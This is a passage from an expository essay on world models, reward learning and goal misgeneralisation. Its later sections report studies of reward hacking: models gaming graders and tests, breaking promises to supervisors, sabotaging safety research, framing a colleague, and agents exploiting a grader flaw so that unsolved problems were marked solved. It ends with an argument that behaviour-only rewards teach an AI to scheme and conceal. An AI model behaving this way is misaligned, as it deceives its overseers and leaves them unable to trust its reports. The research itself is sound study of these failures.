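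Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process several lines and positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though the distance depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences learned in training can override the look-ahead, so a bad move does not prove that the look-ahead missed a better one.

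## Whether every capable agent must have a world model

The Sokoban network and the blind robots learned models of their worlds, but some other program might perform as well without one. AI researchers argued for decades about whether this is possible before anyone offered a proof.

### The world as its own model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent action does not need the kind of internal representation that most AI researchers were trying to build. His robots had several layers of control, each linking what the robot sensed fairly directly to what it did. For example, one layer steered the robot away from obstacles, while another made it wander. Brooks held that the world is its own best model. A robot like his needs no stored map to avoid a chair, because it can sense the chair again whenever it has to.

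*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes Brooks as proposing that all intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of the world. His position was more moderate. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 history with the same title as his paper, quotes him complaining that critics thought he allowed no representation at all. He objected mainly to the objective model that many AI researchers thought a robot needed, one that lists every object and tracks it over time.

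Looking again works well for avoiding chairs, but it shows a robot only what is there now. The robot can't see what would follow from an action it has not taken, and some actions cannot be undone. Brooks's approach therefore works best where mistakes do little harm and everything that matters is in view.

### The hypothesis that reward is enough

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that reward is enough to bring about intelligence, because an agent that maximises reward in a rich world will acquire whatever abilities this requires. An animal rewarded only for eating, for example, might have to learn to recognise food, remember where it grows and keep away from predators. Silver and his colleagues did not argue, as Brooks had, that agents can do without models.

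The hypothesis has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", a statement quoted in the slides *Reward 2022* (2022). AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, similarly says that reward may be enough to understand intelligence. The weak reading could be true of an animal born with most of its abilities. On the strong reading, intelligence can "emerge naturally" from maximising reward, as Silver and Sutton (2025) write in a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Only the strong reading predicts what will happen when someone trains a program.

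TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Chomsky made a similar complaint about Skinner's use of "reinforcement". If a theorist can credit any ability to reward after the ability has appeared, the theory does not predict which abilities a given reward will produce.

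In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that the hypothesis overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism and that maximising reward cannot explain knowledge, perception or language. The comparison with behaviourism is only partly fair, because Skinner thought inner states were irrelevant to explaining behaviour, whereas Silver and his co-authors expect reward to produce inner abilities, which may include a world model.

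Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a more specific objection in *Reward Is Not Enough*. A young songbird needs a reward for singing well, or its song will not improve. But it also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and if singing is rewarding only when it sounds good, the worst singers, who need the most practice, will practise least. Byrnes proposes giving different parts of the brain different rewards. A bird has too few offspring to learn much from a single reward for eventual success, such as reproducing, although such a reward would in principle also teach it to practise.

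Silver and Sutton now want AI systems to rely less on human text and human ratings. When people rate advice before anyone has tried it, the system learns to give advice that looks good to them and cannot discover better advice that they underrate. Silver and Sutton would instead base rewards on results, such as a student's exam marks or a user's resting heart rate. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another 100 million by reinforcement learning.

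They also want to give such agents a world model. Before a health assistant recommended a gym, its model would predict how the user's heart rate and sleep might change, and the assistant would correct the model when its predictions were wrong. So two leading defenders of reward-based learning accept that an agent can benefit from a model, and they propose training it on errors in predicting both the world and reward. They present the model as one possible design and do not argue that every capable agent must have one.

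### A theorem about flexible agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. Their proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P(s′|s,a). The agent can always see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. This setup does not include reward, so the theorem applies however the agent learned its behavior.

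A goal is a set of states the agent must reach immediately, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to reach several goals in order, and the depth *n* is the number of goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a repair robot might have to either fix a machine in five steps or find an engineer and report the fault. This goal has a depth of 5, the length of the longer sequence.

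The agent is a policy that picks each action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate (here not the prediction error of the temporal-difference rule). If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

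Anyone who knows what such an agent would do for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P. The error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives the largest possible error in a few cases.

| Probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.14 |
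| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have an accurate world model if it can do so on long enough goals. However, the model may be wrong about rare events. Even if the allowed error is only 0.02, an agent could treat an event that happens once in a hundred times as impossible.

### How choices reveal probabilities

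Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of a robot's pushes, and someone wants to find this number only by asking what the robot would do. The robot's goal is to push the door ten times, returning to the same place after each push, and to get one of two results: the door opens at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. They design the goal so that the robot's choice of action shows which result it is aiming for.

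| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

The best possible robot changes its choice at *r* = 7. If the door opened only half the time, the robot would change at *r* = 5. The questioner can therefore infer from a change at 7 that the door opens on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. With 100 pushes, a change at 70 would narrow the range to between 69.4 and 70.4 per cent.

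A less reliable robot may choose the worse option when the two are close. If δ is 0.5, the robot can choose an option half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it might change its choice at 6, 7 or 8. This gives the questioner a wider range, so the error bound grows with δ.

The robot's choices are enough for the questioner to work out how often the door opens, without watching the door or examining the robot's internal workings. The policy that produces those choices must therefore contain that information.

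This method cannot estimate probabilities from the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose an agent wants a light to come on at the next step, and the left lever turns it on more often than the right one. The agent will press the left lever whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent. Its choice shows which lever is more likely to work but puts no limit on either probability. To compare a probability with a chosen number *r*, the questioner needs a longer goal that counts outcomes over several steps.

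Richens and colleagues proved that no other method would work either, because an agent's choices can be optimal for every one-step goal and still be consistent with any values of the probabilities. So an agent with only immediate goals does not need a world model. A rat could press a lever for food without one, although the revaluation experiments show that many rats know more than the task requires.

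### What the theorem leaves open

Few interesting worlds meet all the theorem's conditions. Sokoban does not, because a player who pushes a box into a corner can never return to the earlier position. The blind robots' houses do not either, because the robots could sense only their own movement. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent must learn about the parts of its world it cannot see.

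The condition on goals is also demanding. The proof needs the agent to be good at only a small set of simple either-or goals, rather than every goal up to depth *n*. But hardly anyone would give a robot goals like these, such as "make the door open at most 35 times or more than 35 times". The theorem would not apply to a robot that was excellent at cleaning and cooking but hopeless at these goals.

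An experiment suggests that the result does not depend on meeting this condition exactly. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, using records of varying length from a policy that acted at random. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the error bound guaranteed nothing about any of them. Even so, the models that the researchers recovered from the agents' choices had a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small world.

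The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. The agent could be a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. One could recover the door's odds from this table, but the agent would only be looking up actions. Li and colleagues did not consider a similar look-up table for tic-tac-toe to have a model of the game. They require a model to be simple to read out, whereas Richens and colleagues may query an agent about many goals to calculate a single probability.

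A table covering all goals and histories would be too large to store, so a real agent that met the conditions would probably have to store the information more compactly and compute from it. This argument is a good reason to expect planning, but it is not part of the proof.

People have often cited a 1970 theorem for a similar conclusion. In it, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a regulator meeting certain strong assumptions always responds to the same state in the same way. By that standard, a machine that took the same action in every state would count as a model. The new theorem is a clear improvement because it shows how to recover the actual probabilities of the agent's world.

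Richens and colleagues also criticise the use of causal interventions to prove that a network has a world model. They argue that expecting a network to behave as if the world had changed already comes close to assuming that it has a causal model, so the argument risks being circular. This criticism is too strong if it is meant to cover every such experiment, because an intervention can fail to have the expected effect, so the test does not assume a positive result. When Ma and Rui overwrote the rhyme stored at the line break, three of the four language models they compared almost never adopted the new rhyme.

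An agent can also meet the theorem's conditions without knowing what causes what. Suppose a lamp and a bell in a factory always come on at the same moment. A robot that knows this can plan well without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone removed the lamp, the robot would need to know that to predict whether the bell would still ring. In an earlier paper, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. An agent therefore needs more knowledge to adapt to changes in its world than to pursue new goals in the same world.

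### Recovering a model from stored values

Many agents store how much reward they expect from each action but do not choose between elaborate either-or goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, co-written by Richens, extends the argument to such agents when they have trained on several rewards.

The values an agent learns for a single reward are often not enough to reveal where its actions lead. Suppose a maze has one goal worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A square two steps from the goal has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If there are two such squares, the actions that lead to them have the same stored value, so an observer cannot tell from the value which square an action leads to. Now suppose the agent has also learned values for a second goal, one step from the first square and five from the other. For that goal, the squares have values of 0.9 and about 0.59, so the observer can tell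 the two actions apart.

The recovery method, P-learning, holds the agent's values fixed and adjusts a model of the world until it fits them. This reverses ordinary value learning, which adjusts the values to fit what happens in the world. If the agent trained on too few rewards, several models will fit equally well, and the result will depend partly on the model P-learning started from. Researchers could then mistake their own starting guess for the agent's knowledge.

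The number of rewards that suffice depends on the world. In a finite world where each action has one certain result, a single reward is enough if it gives every state a different value. When results are uncertain, the researchers' general guarantee requires at least as many rewards as states, because each reward supplies one equation and every possible next state has an unknown probability.

Fewer goals were sometimes enough in the experiments. In a grid of four rooms, the researchers recovered a nearly perfect model from one goal when the outcome of each move was certain, from four when a wind could push the agent off course, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four target positions. The model they recovered from this agent was also accurate about the arm's speed, although the rewards never depended directly on speed. New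 policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds.

The original agent could not have done this by itself, because it had learned values only for positions. Those values contained enough information to pursue new goals, but researchers had to extract it and use it to train another policy. A model-free learner can therefore contain a world model that it cannot use.

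### Networks that fail at latent learning

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) found that trained networks are often not good at latent learning, even though training on many goals can leave so much information in an agent. *Latent learning* compared what networks could do with information they had practised using and with information they had only come across.

One task used made-up facts about 1,000 things, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that "fep are meeker than dax". The networks trained on 20,000 facts and on the reversed versions of all but 200. They could repeat the original facts, and could reverse a fact given in their current input. They scored close to zero when they had to produce the 200 missing reversals from memory.

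Another task used 4,096 codebooks, each assigning codes to 40 symbols. The networks trained on every codebook in full, but for some codebooks they never trained on encoding certain symbols. Afterwards they could reproduce the codes for those symbols, and could use them when the input included the codebook. Without the codebook in the input, they almost always failed to encode messages made of those symbols.

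The researchers based a third task on Tolman's work. They used reward to train agents in 3,072 mazes, each with 49 small rooms and 20 objects. The agents could see only nearby squares. In each maze they practised going to 15 of the objects, often passing the other five. When the researchers sent them to those five for the first time, they did much worse than on the practised objects. They still scored above zero, partly because an agent can sometimes find an object just by exploring. Agents trained on examples of the best routes, in 100 smaller mazes, had the same difficulty.

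The agents had also been trained to reconstruct what they saw, which encouraged them to represent the neglected objects but did not teach them how to reach those objects. By contrast, Keller and colleagues' programs could turn what they learned by exploring into a policy because they practised each new task inside their world model.

Lampinen and colleagues gave the networks access to past experience by putting at least one relevant earlier document or maze run into their input, usually along with some irrelevant ones. With this help, the networks did very well on the missing reversals and the unpractised codes. The maze agents also improved substantially, though they still reached the five neglected objects much less often than the practised ones. Irrelevant experiences alone did not help with the reversals, and neither did training on more text at a time.

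The networks also had to learn how to use a retrieved memory. Some training examples showed a fact together with its reversal, or a codebook together with a message in its code. When the researchers removed these examples, scores with retrieval dropped to about 12 per cent for reversals and 6 per cent for codes. The researchers also made retrieval easy by choosing the relevant memories themselves, whereas an agent on its own would have to find the right one among everything it had experienced.

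Lampinen and colleagues conclude that latent learning is an important difference between natural and artificial intelligence. Their comparison with animals is less secure than their results from networks. They describe rats that ignored food and water while exploring a maze, then hurried to the right place once they were hungry or thirsty. But such experiments gave contradictory results, and Blodgett's better-supported finding was about rats learning a route, not about their learning the location of objects they had no use for.

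Networks sometimes succeed. When Lampinen and colleagues included strong associations in the training text, such as many facts linking birds with wings, networks could infer facts that were absent from it, including many reversals. In an earlier study, some training documents said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and others said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent AI's system, the language models sometimes answered in German. Success rates in such studies are usually low, and associations may explain some of the successes. Lampinen and colleagues trained text networks from scratch on artificial data, so their results do not show how often the much larger models of late 2026 fail in this way.

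### Which goals require which knowledge

These failures are compatible with the theorem, which applies only to agents that succeed at the goals in question. The maze agents did badly when sent to the five neglected objects, so the theorem does not imply that they had learned where those objects were.

Practising with 15 objects taught the agents little about the other five, whereas four target positions were enough to teach another agent about the speed of an arm. This is probably because the arm's speed affects where it will be next, so the agent had to take speed into account to value its actions correctly. The location of a red sphere, however, usually makes no difference to the best route to a blue pyramid. Training on a set of goals pushes a learner to learn whatever affects those goals, but it may learn nothing else.

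The codebook result poses a separate difficulty, because those networks had stored the missing information and could reproduce it. Richens and colleagues' method can recover only information that affects an agent's choices, so it would miss information that is stored but not used. They acknowledge that an agent may hold more information about its world than they can extract, for instance if it plans badly.

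A defender of the view that reward is enough could accept all of this and reply that a rich world contains many goals. Silver and Sutton's proposed agents would get different rewards depending on each user's goal, such as learning Spanish or getting fit. If such an agent became good at enough long tasks, it would need a broad model, and reward might well have produced it. But the variety of tasks would then matter as much as the reward. An agent that pursued one narrow goal could earn as large a share of the possible reward while learning far less about the world.

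Richens and colleagues suggest that something similar explains why animals have world models. An animal that may die at its first failure cannot learn every dangerous task by repetition, so it must know enough to get new tasks right the first time. Natural selection could therefore have favoured animals that learn about their surroundings before they need the information. This explanation is speculative, but it would account for rats that learn a maze without a food reward.

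## One reward signal, several possible goals

An agent with an accurate world model could use it to pursue many goals. Training by reward rules some of them out, but several may earn the same reward during training. The agent's behaviour then doesn't show which goal it has learned until something in its surroundings changes.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

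The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the rewarded one only during training. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly in a way its designers did not intend. Here the designers had chosen the right reward, and the agents scored badly on it.

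When the coin is always at the end of the level, "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions and the same 10 points. The reward therefore can't favour either goal, and the result depends on which one the network learns more easily. Similarly, a rat that always started from the same arm of the plus maze could have learned either to go to a particular place or to make a particular turn.

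An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

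Each agent consisted of a policy and a value function. The value function gave high estimates near the end of a level, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the value function gave its highest estimate just in front of the wall, but the policy continued through it in all 114 runs that reached it. The same reward had therefore produced a policy that goes right and a value function that favours the wall, and neither depended much on the coin.

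In another game, agents had to open chests with keys and earned reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them, although half were useless.

### What decides which goal an agent learns

More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and co-workers repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level later went for coins anywhere in a level.

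Designers can also change the training objective. Suppose the coin lies at the end of 98 per cent of levels, and an agent that ignores it hits it by luck in half of the others. Its average reward is 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, only 0.1 below the maximum, so training for the highest average reward would do little to change its behaviour. But its regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward it got, is 10 in every level where it misses the coin. Training that prioritises the levels with the most regret would therefore concentrate on the levels where the agent misses the coin.

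*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can come close to the highest average reward and still misgeneralise, but that this cannot happen if it comes close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always get close to that minimum. No method of this kind can help if the coin is at the end of every level the designers can supply.

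Later work has also made the learned goals easier to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then offered them 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Using a single score per object for each agent, the researchers could predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing.

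Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in their maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. In Brown and Young's experiment, goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of training could change what it pursued.

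Brown and Young predicted these preferences from the agents' training histories, using a method partly inspired by Robert Rescorla's models of animal conditioning. The method explains present goals by past rewards, as a behaviourist might want, but it also requires knowing which features stand out to the network, and the rewards do not contain that information.

### Reward as a cause and as an aim

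In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a trained agent but need not be what the agent aims at, although people often describe such agents as trying to maximise reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient training, the kind used for the CoinRun agents and the Sokoban network. In this training, reward determines how much the algorithm strengthens or weakens the computations that led to an action, and the agent need not represent reward at all.

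Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are about rubbish and bins. Computations about the button contribute little to the robot's success, so training does not strengthen them much. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no tendency to press it. Turner adds that a robot able to foresee the consequences would have a reason to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself for pressing it would gradually train it to press buttons instead of binning rubbish.

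Turner argues that selecting the agents that get the most reward does not necessarily favour agents that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have.

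Turner claimed only that reward does not automatically become an agent's main aim. He expected capable agents to value reward to some degree, and he accepted that a program designed to maximise reward would do so.

That exception matters for agents that plan with an explicit model of reward, as MuZero does. Suppose the rubbish robot's model predicts a reward of 1 for clearing up and 10 for taking over the button. A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will take over the button, although nobody has ever rewarded it for touching one. So critics argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would aim at reward.

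This objection holds if the model predicts reward correctly. But the robot's experience is equally consistent with "binned rubbish brings reward" and "a pressed button brings reward", and a model that has learned the first will predict no reward for taking over the button. Explicit planning makes an agent more likely to aim for reward, but the CoinRun problem can recur in the agent's model of reward.

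Language models weaken Turner's argument in another way, as he acknowledged in 2025. They are trained on text about reward before they are trained with reward, so computations about reward may already be active when reward training begins, and that training can strengthen them. He still distinguishes seeking reward for its own sake from cheating on a task. A model that cheats on a test may be aiming only to pass it.

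### A test for reward-seeking

A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's work. A model that does what its grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader and the developers agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. In one experiment, one copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

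The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during training on capabilities and without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The late version was also more inclined to side with the grader on coding style, but how it handled conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. This makes it less likely that the model had just become more responsive to documents in general.

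The experiment tests the causal effect of changing a belief, and it is good evidence that reward training can make a language model take its grader into account. It doesn't show that reward was the model's final aim, because a model might please its grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. The results also come from versions of the model without safety training, so they don't establish how the released model behaves.

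### Cheating and its effects elsewhere

Højmark and colleagues also found that a model trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to its grader's preferences as the original model. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, had reported a wider effect in November 2025. They used reward to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, in which cheating was possible. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with people who had harmful aims. The misbehavior was much less common when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

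Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights are public. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. They then tested the models in unrelated situations, including one where they could frame a colleague for misconduct, and averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. Models from five training runs without permission to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with permission also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

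The submitted code and test results alone would have shown cheating in both groups, but training had taught the groups different things beyond the task. One explanation is that the models already associated cheating with bad conduct in general, from earlier training text. Rewarding a forbidden cheat would then strengthen bad conduct in general, while rewarding a permitted one would mostly strengthen doing what the prompt allows.

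A behaviourist can fairly reply that the prompt is part of the situation, and that only further tests of behaviour revealed the difference. The result counts against judging a model by its rewarded behaviour alone, but not against testing its behaviour more widely. Some researchers expect that such rewards would also teach a model to conceal its misconduct.

Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments is harder to answer in this way, because wider tests were also misleading. Before the reward training, they gave the model about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, kept this view when challenged, and approved of its own cheating when shown it. But after reward training without a permissive prompt, it misbehaved more than models that had not been given the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The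 documents had already raised the score on one of the ten measures before the reward training, but the difference remained when the researchers left that measure out.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed the model's statements without breaking its older association between cheating and misconduct, and may even have strengthened that association. Documents could also create a new association. After the model was given documents saying that models which cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences, and then learned to cheat, its reasoning focused more on consequences.

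The permission technique also works when a model learns from examples. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained models to imitate cheating solutions to prompts that asked for cheating. These models cheated less under ordinary prompts than models trained on the same solutions without that request. Prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training were usually better at preventing it when used in training.

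A simplified calculation suggests why. In prediction training, the push towards an answer is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If the model's probability of cheating is 0.01 under an ordinary prompt and 0.5 when asked to cheat, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The request already accounts for much of the behaviour, so training has less to change in the model.

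Permission is only a partial remedy. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts, and that the technique can hinder the learning of wanted behaviour. It proposes adding a small set of clean examples in varied contexts. Keeping all cheating out of the training examples is also difficult. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to cheat when only 1 per cent of the examples contained cheating, and later reward training amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task.

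### When cheating does not spread

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four public models from two families. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. When the prompt described the cheats, the overall rate of misbehaviour was only 4 to 6 per cent in the most affected models. In other versions it reached about 15 per cent, largely because of the test with the colleague, whom one model framed in 71 per cent of trials. According to Jose and Stastny, permission to cheat had no measurable benefit in these experiments.

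In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models on a more varied set of coding tasks. The models learned on their own to cheat and sometimes cheated on new kinds of task, but they showed almost no wider misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov then continued the training with a prompt that condemned cheating in the strongest terms. The models soon cheated as before, and their behaviour elsewhere did not get worse.

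This is a problem for the explanation that rewarding a forbidden act teaches a model to be bad in general. The prohibition may have had no effect because the models learned to ignore it; their written reasoning never mentioned it. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned separate tricks rather than a general trait. They also suspect that the invented documents in some earlier studies encouraged models to treat cheating as a sign of bad character. Both of their models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when trained on examples of insecure code.

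Together, the experiments show that rewarded cheating can spread. Whether it does depends not only on the reward but also on the model, the training tasks and what the model already associates with cheating.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

AI agents can also start to cheat without any new training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

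The agents copied an act that had succeeded for someone else. Their weights stayed fixed, so what they had learned was in the text they were reading, and no algorithm had strengthened the behaviour as the law of effect would require. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent.

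A behaviourist might say that earlier training rewarded these models for getting work accepted, and that the word "accepted" now acts like the light that signals when a rat's lever press will bring food. Some evidence supports this. With an empty record, single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, while team agents that were not told this cheated in only 4 of 68. But when Vaid removed the labels from the record, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels. Most of the effect in that experiment therefore came from seeing a method that worked, though past rewards may explain why the agents were ready to use it.

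Agents varied a good deal, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating has also spread without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The discovery spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had exploited the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved.

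### Tasks that no stepwise reward can express

In all these cases, one reward was compatible with several goals. But a designer can also know exactly what an agent should do and have no reward of the usual kind that expresses it, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Two co-authors, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, also helped propose that reward is enough for intelligence.

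A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that should pick any one of the four directions and always move that way. The state is the agent's position, (x, y).

Suppose the agent should move right if it enters a square from the left, but up if it enters the same square from below. A reward based on the square and the move has to be the same for moving up in both cases, because the state doesn't record where the agent came from.

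No choice of reward values avoids this if the agent may start on any square. "Always right" and "always up" must both earn the highest possible total from every square, so right and up must both be best moves on every square. Any policy made up entirely of best moves also earns the highest total, so an agent that goes right on one square and up on the next does as well as one that never turns. The reward therefore does not express the task.

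The remedy is to add the last direction to the state, making it (x, y, d). The designer can then give 1 point for the first move and for every move in direction d, and nothing for a turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, three moves earn the following totals:

| Moves | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 1, 1, 1 | 2.71 |
| Right, right, up | 1, 1, 0 | 1.90 |
| Right, up, up | 1, 0, 1 | 1.81 |

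Every turn now reduces the reward, so only agents that never turn earn the maximum. The reward still depends on a single step, but that step now includes the relevant part of the past.

Adding the direction to the state gives a grid of 100 squares up to 500 states, because the direction can take five values, counting "none yet" at the start. Remembering the last ten directions would take about a million states per square. The designer therefore has to know which part of the past matters. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that checks whether a reward exists for a given task in a given finite world, and finds one if it does. They tried it on random tasks in very small worlds, and in nearly every setting some tasks could not be expressed by any reward.

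They also describe a limit that memory does not remove. Two policies may differ only in what the agent does in a state it never reaches. Both policies then earn the same total reward from the start, so no reward function can make one better than the other, even if the designer cares what the agent would do in that state.

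## The argument that judging behaviour alone teaches an AI to conceal

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025), Steven Byrnes, who gave the songbird example, argues that most rewards in use favour the wrong policy. He argues that if designers punish a capable agent whenever they notice it lying or stealing, it will learn to lie and steal where nobody notices.

### Rewards that depend only on outward behaviour

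Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. A game score fits this definition. The CoinRun agents got 10 points for touching the coin, whatever their networks had computed.

The argument also applies to chatbots trained on human ratings. Developers use examples of good and bad answers to train a second network, called a reward model, which then scores each new answer. The reward model's only input is text, so two identical answers earn the same reward even if one came from an attempt to help and the other from a calculation about what raters like.

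Curiosity rewards, including some that Keller and colleagues used, are an exception because they depend partly on the program's own prediction errors. Byrnes does not think this makes an agent safer, and in October 2025 he added a note that curiosity makes the problem harder. He is more interested in human social instincts, which he believes respond to a person's thoughts as well as their acts.

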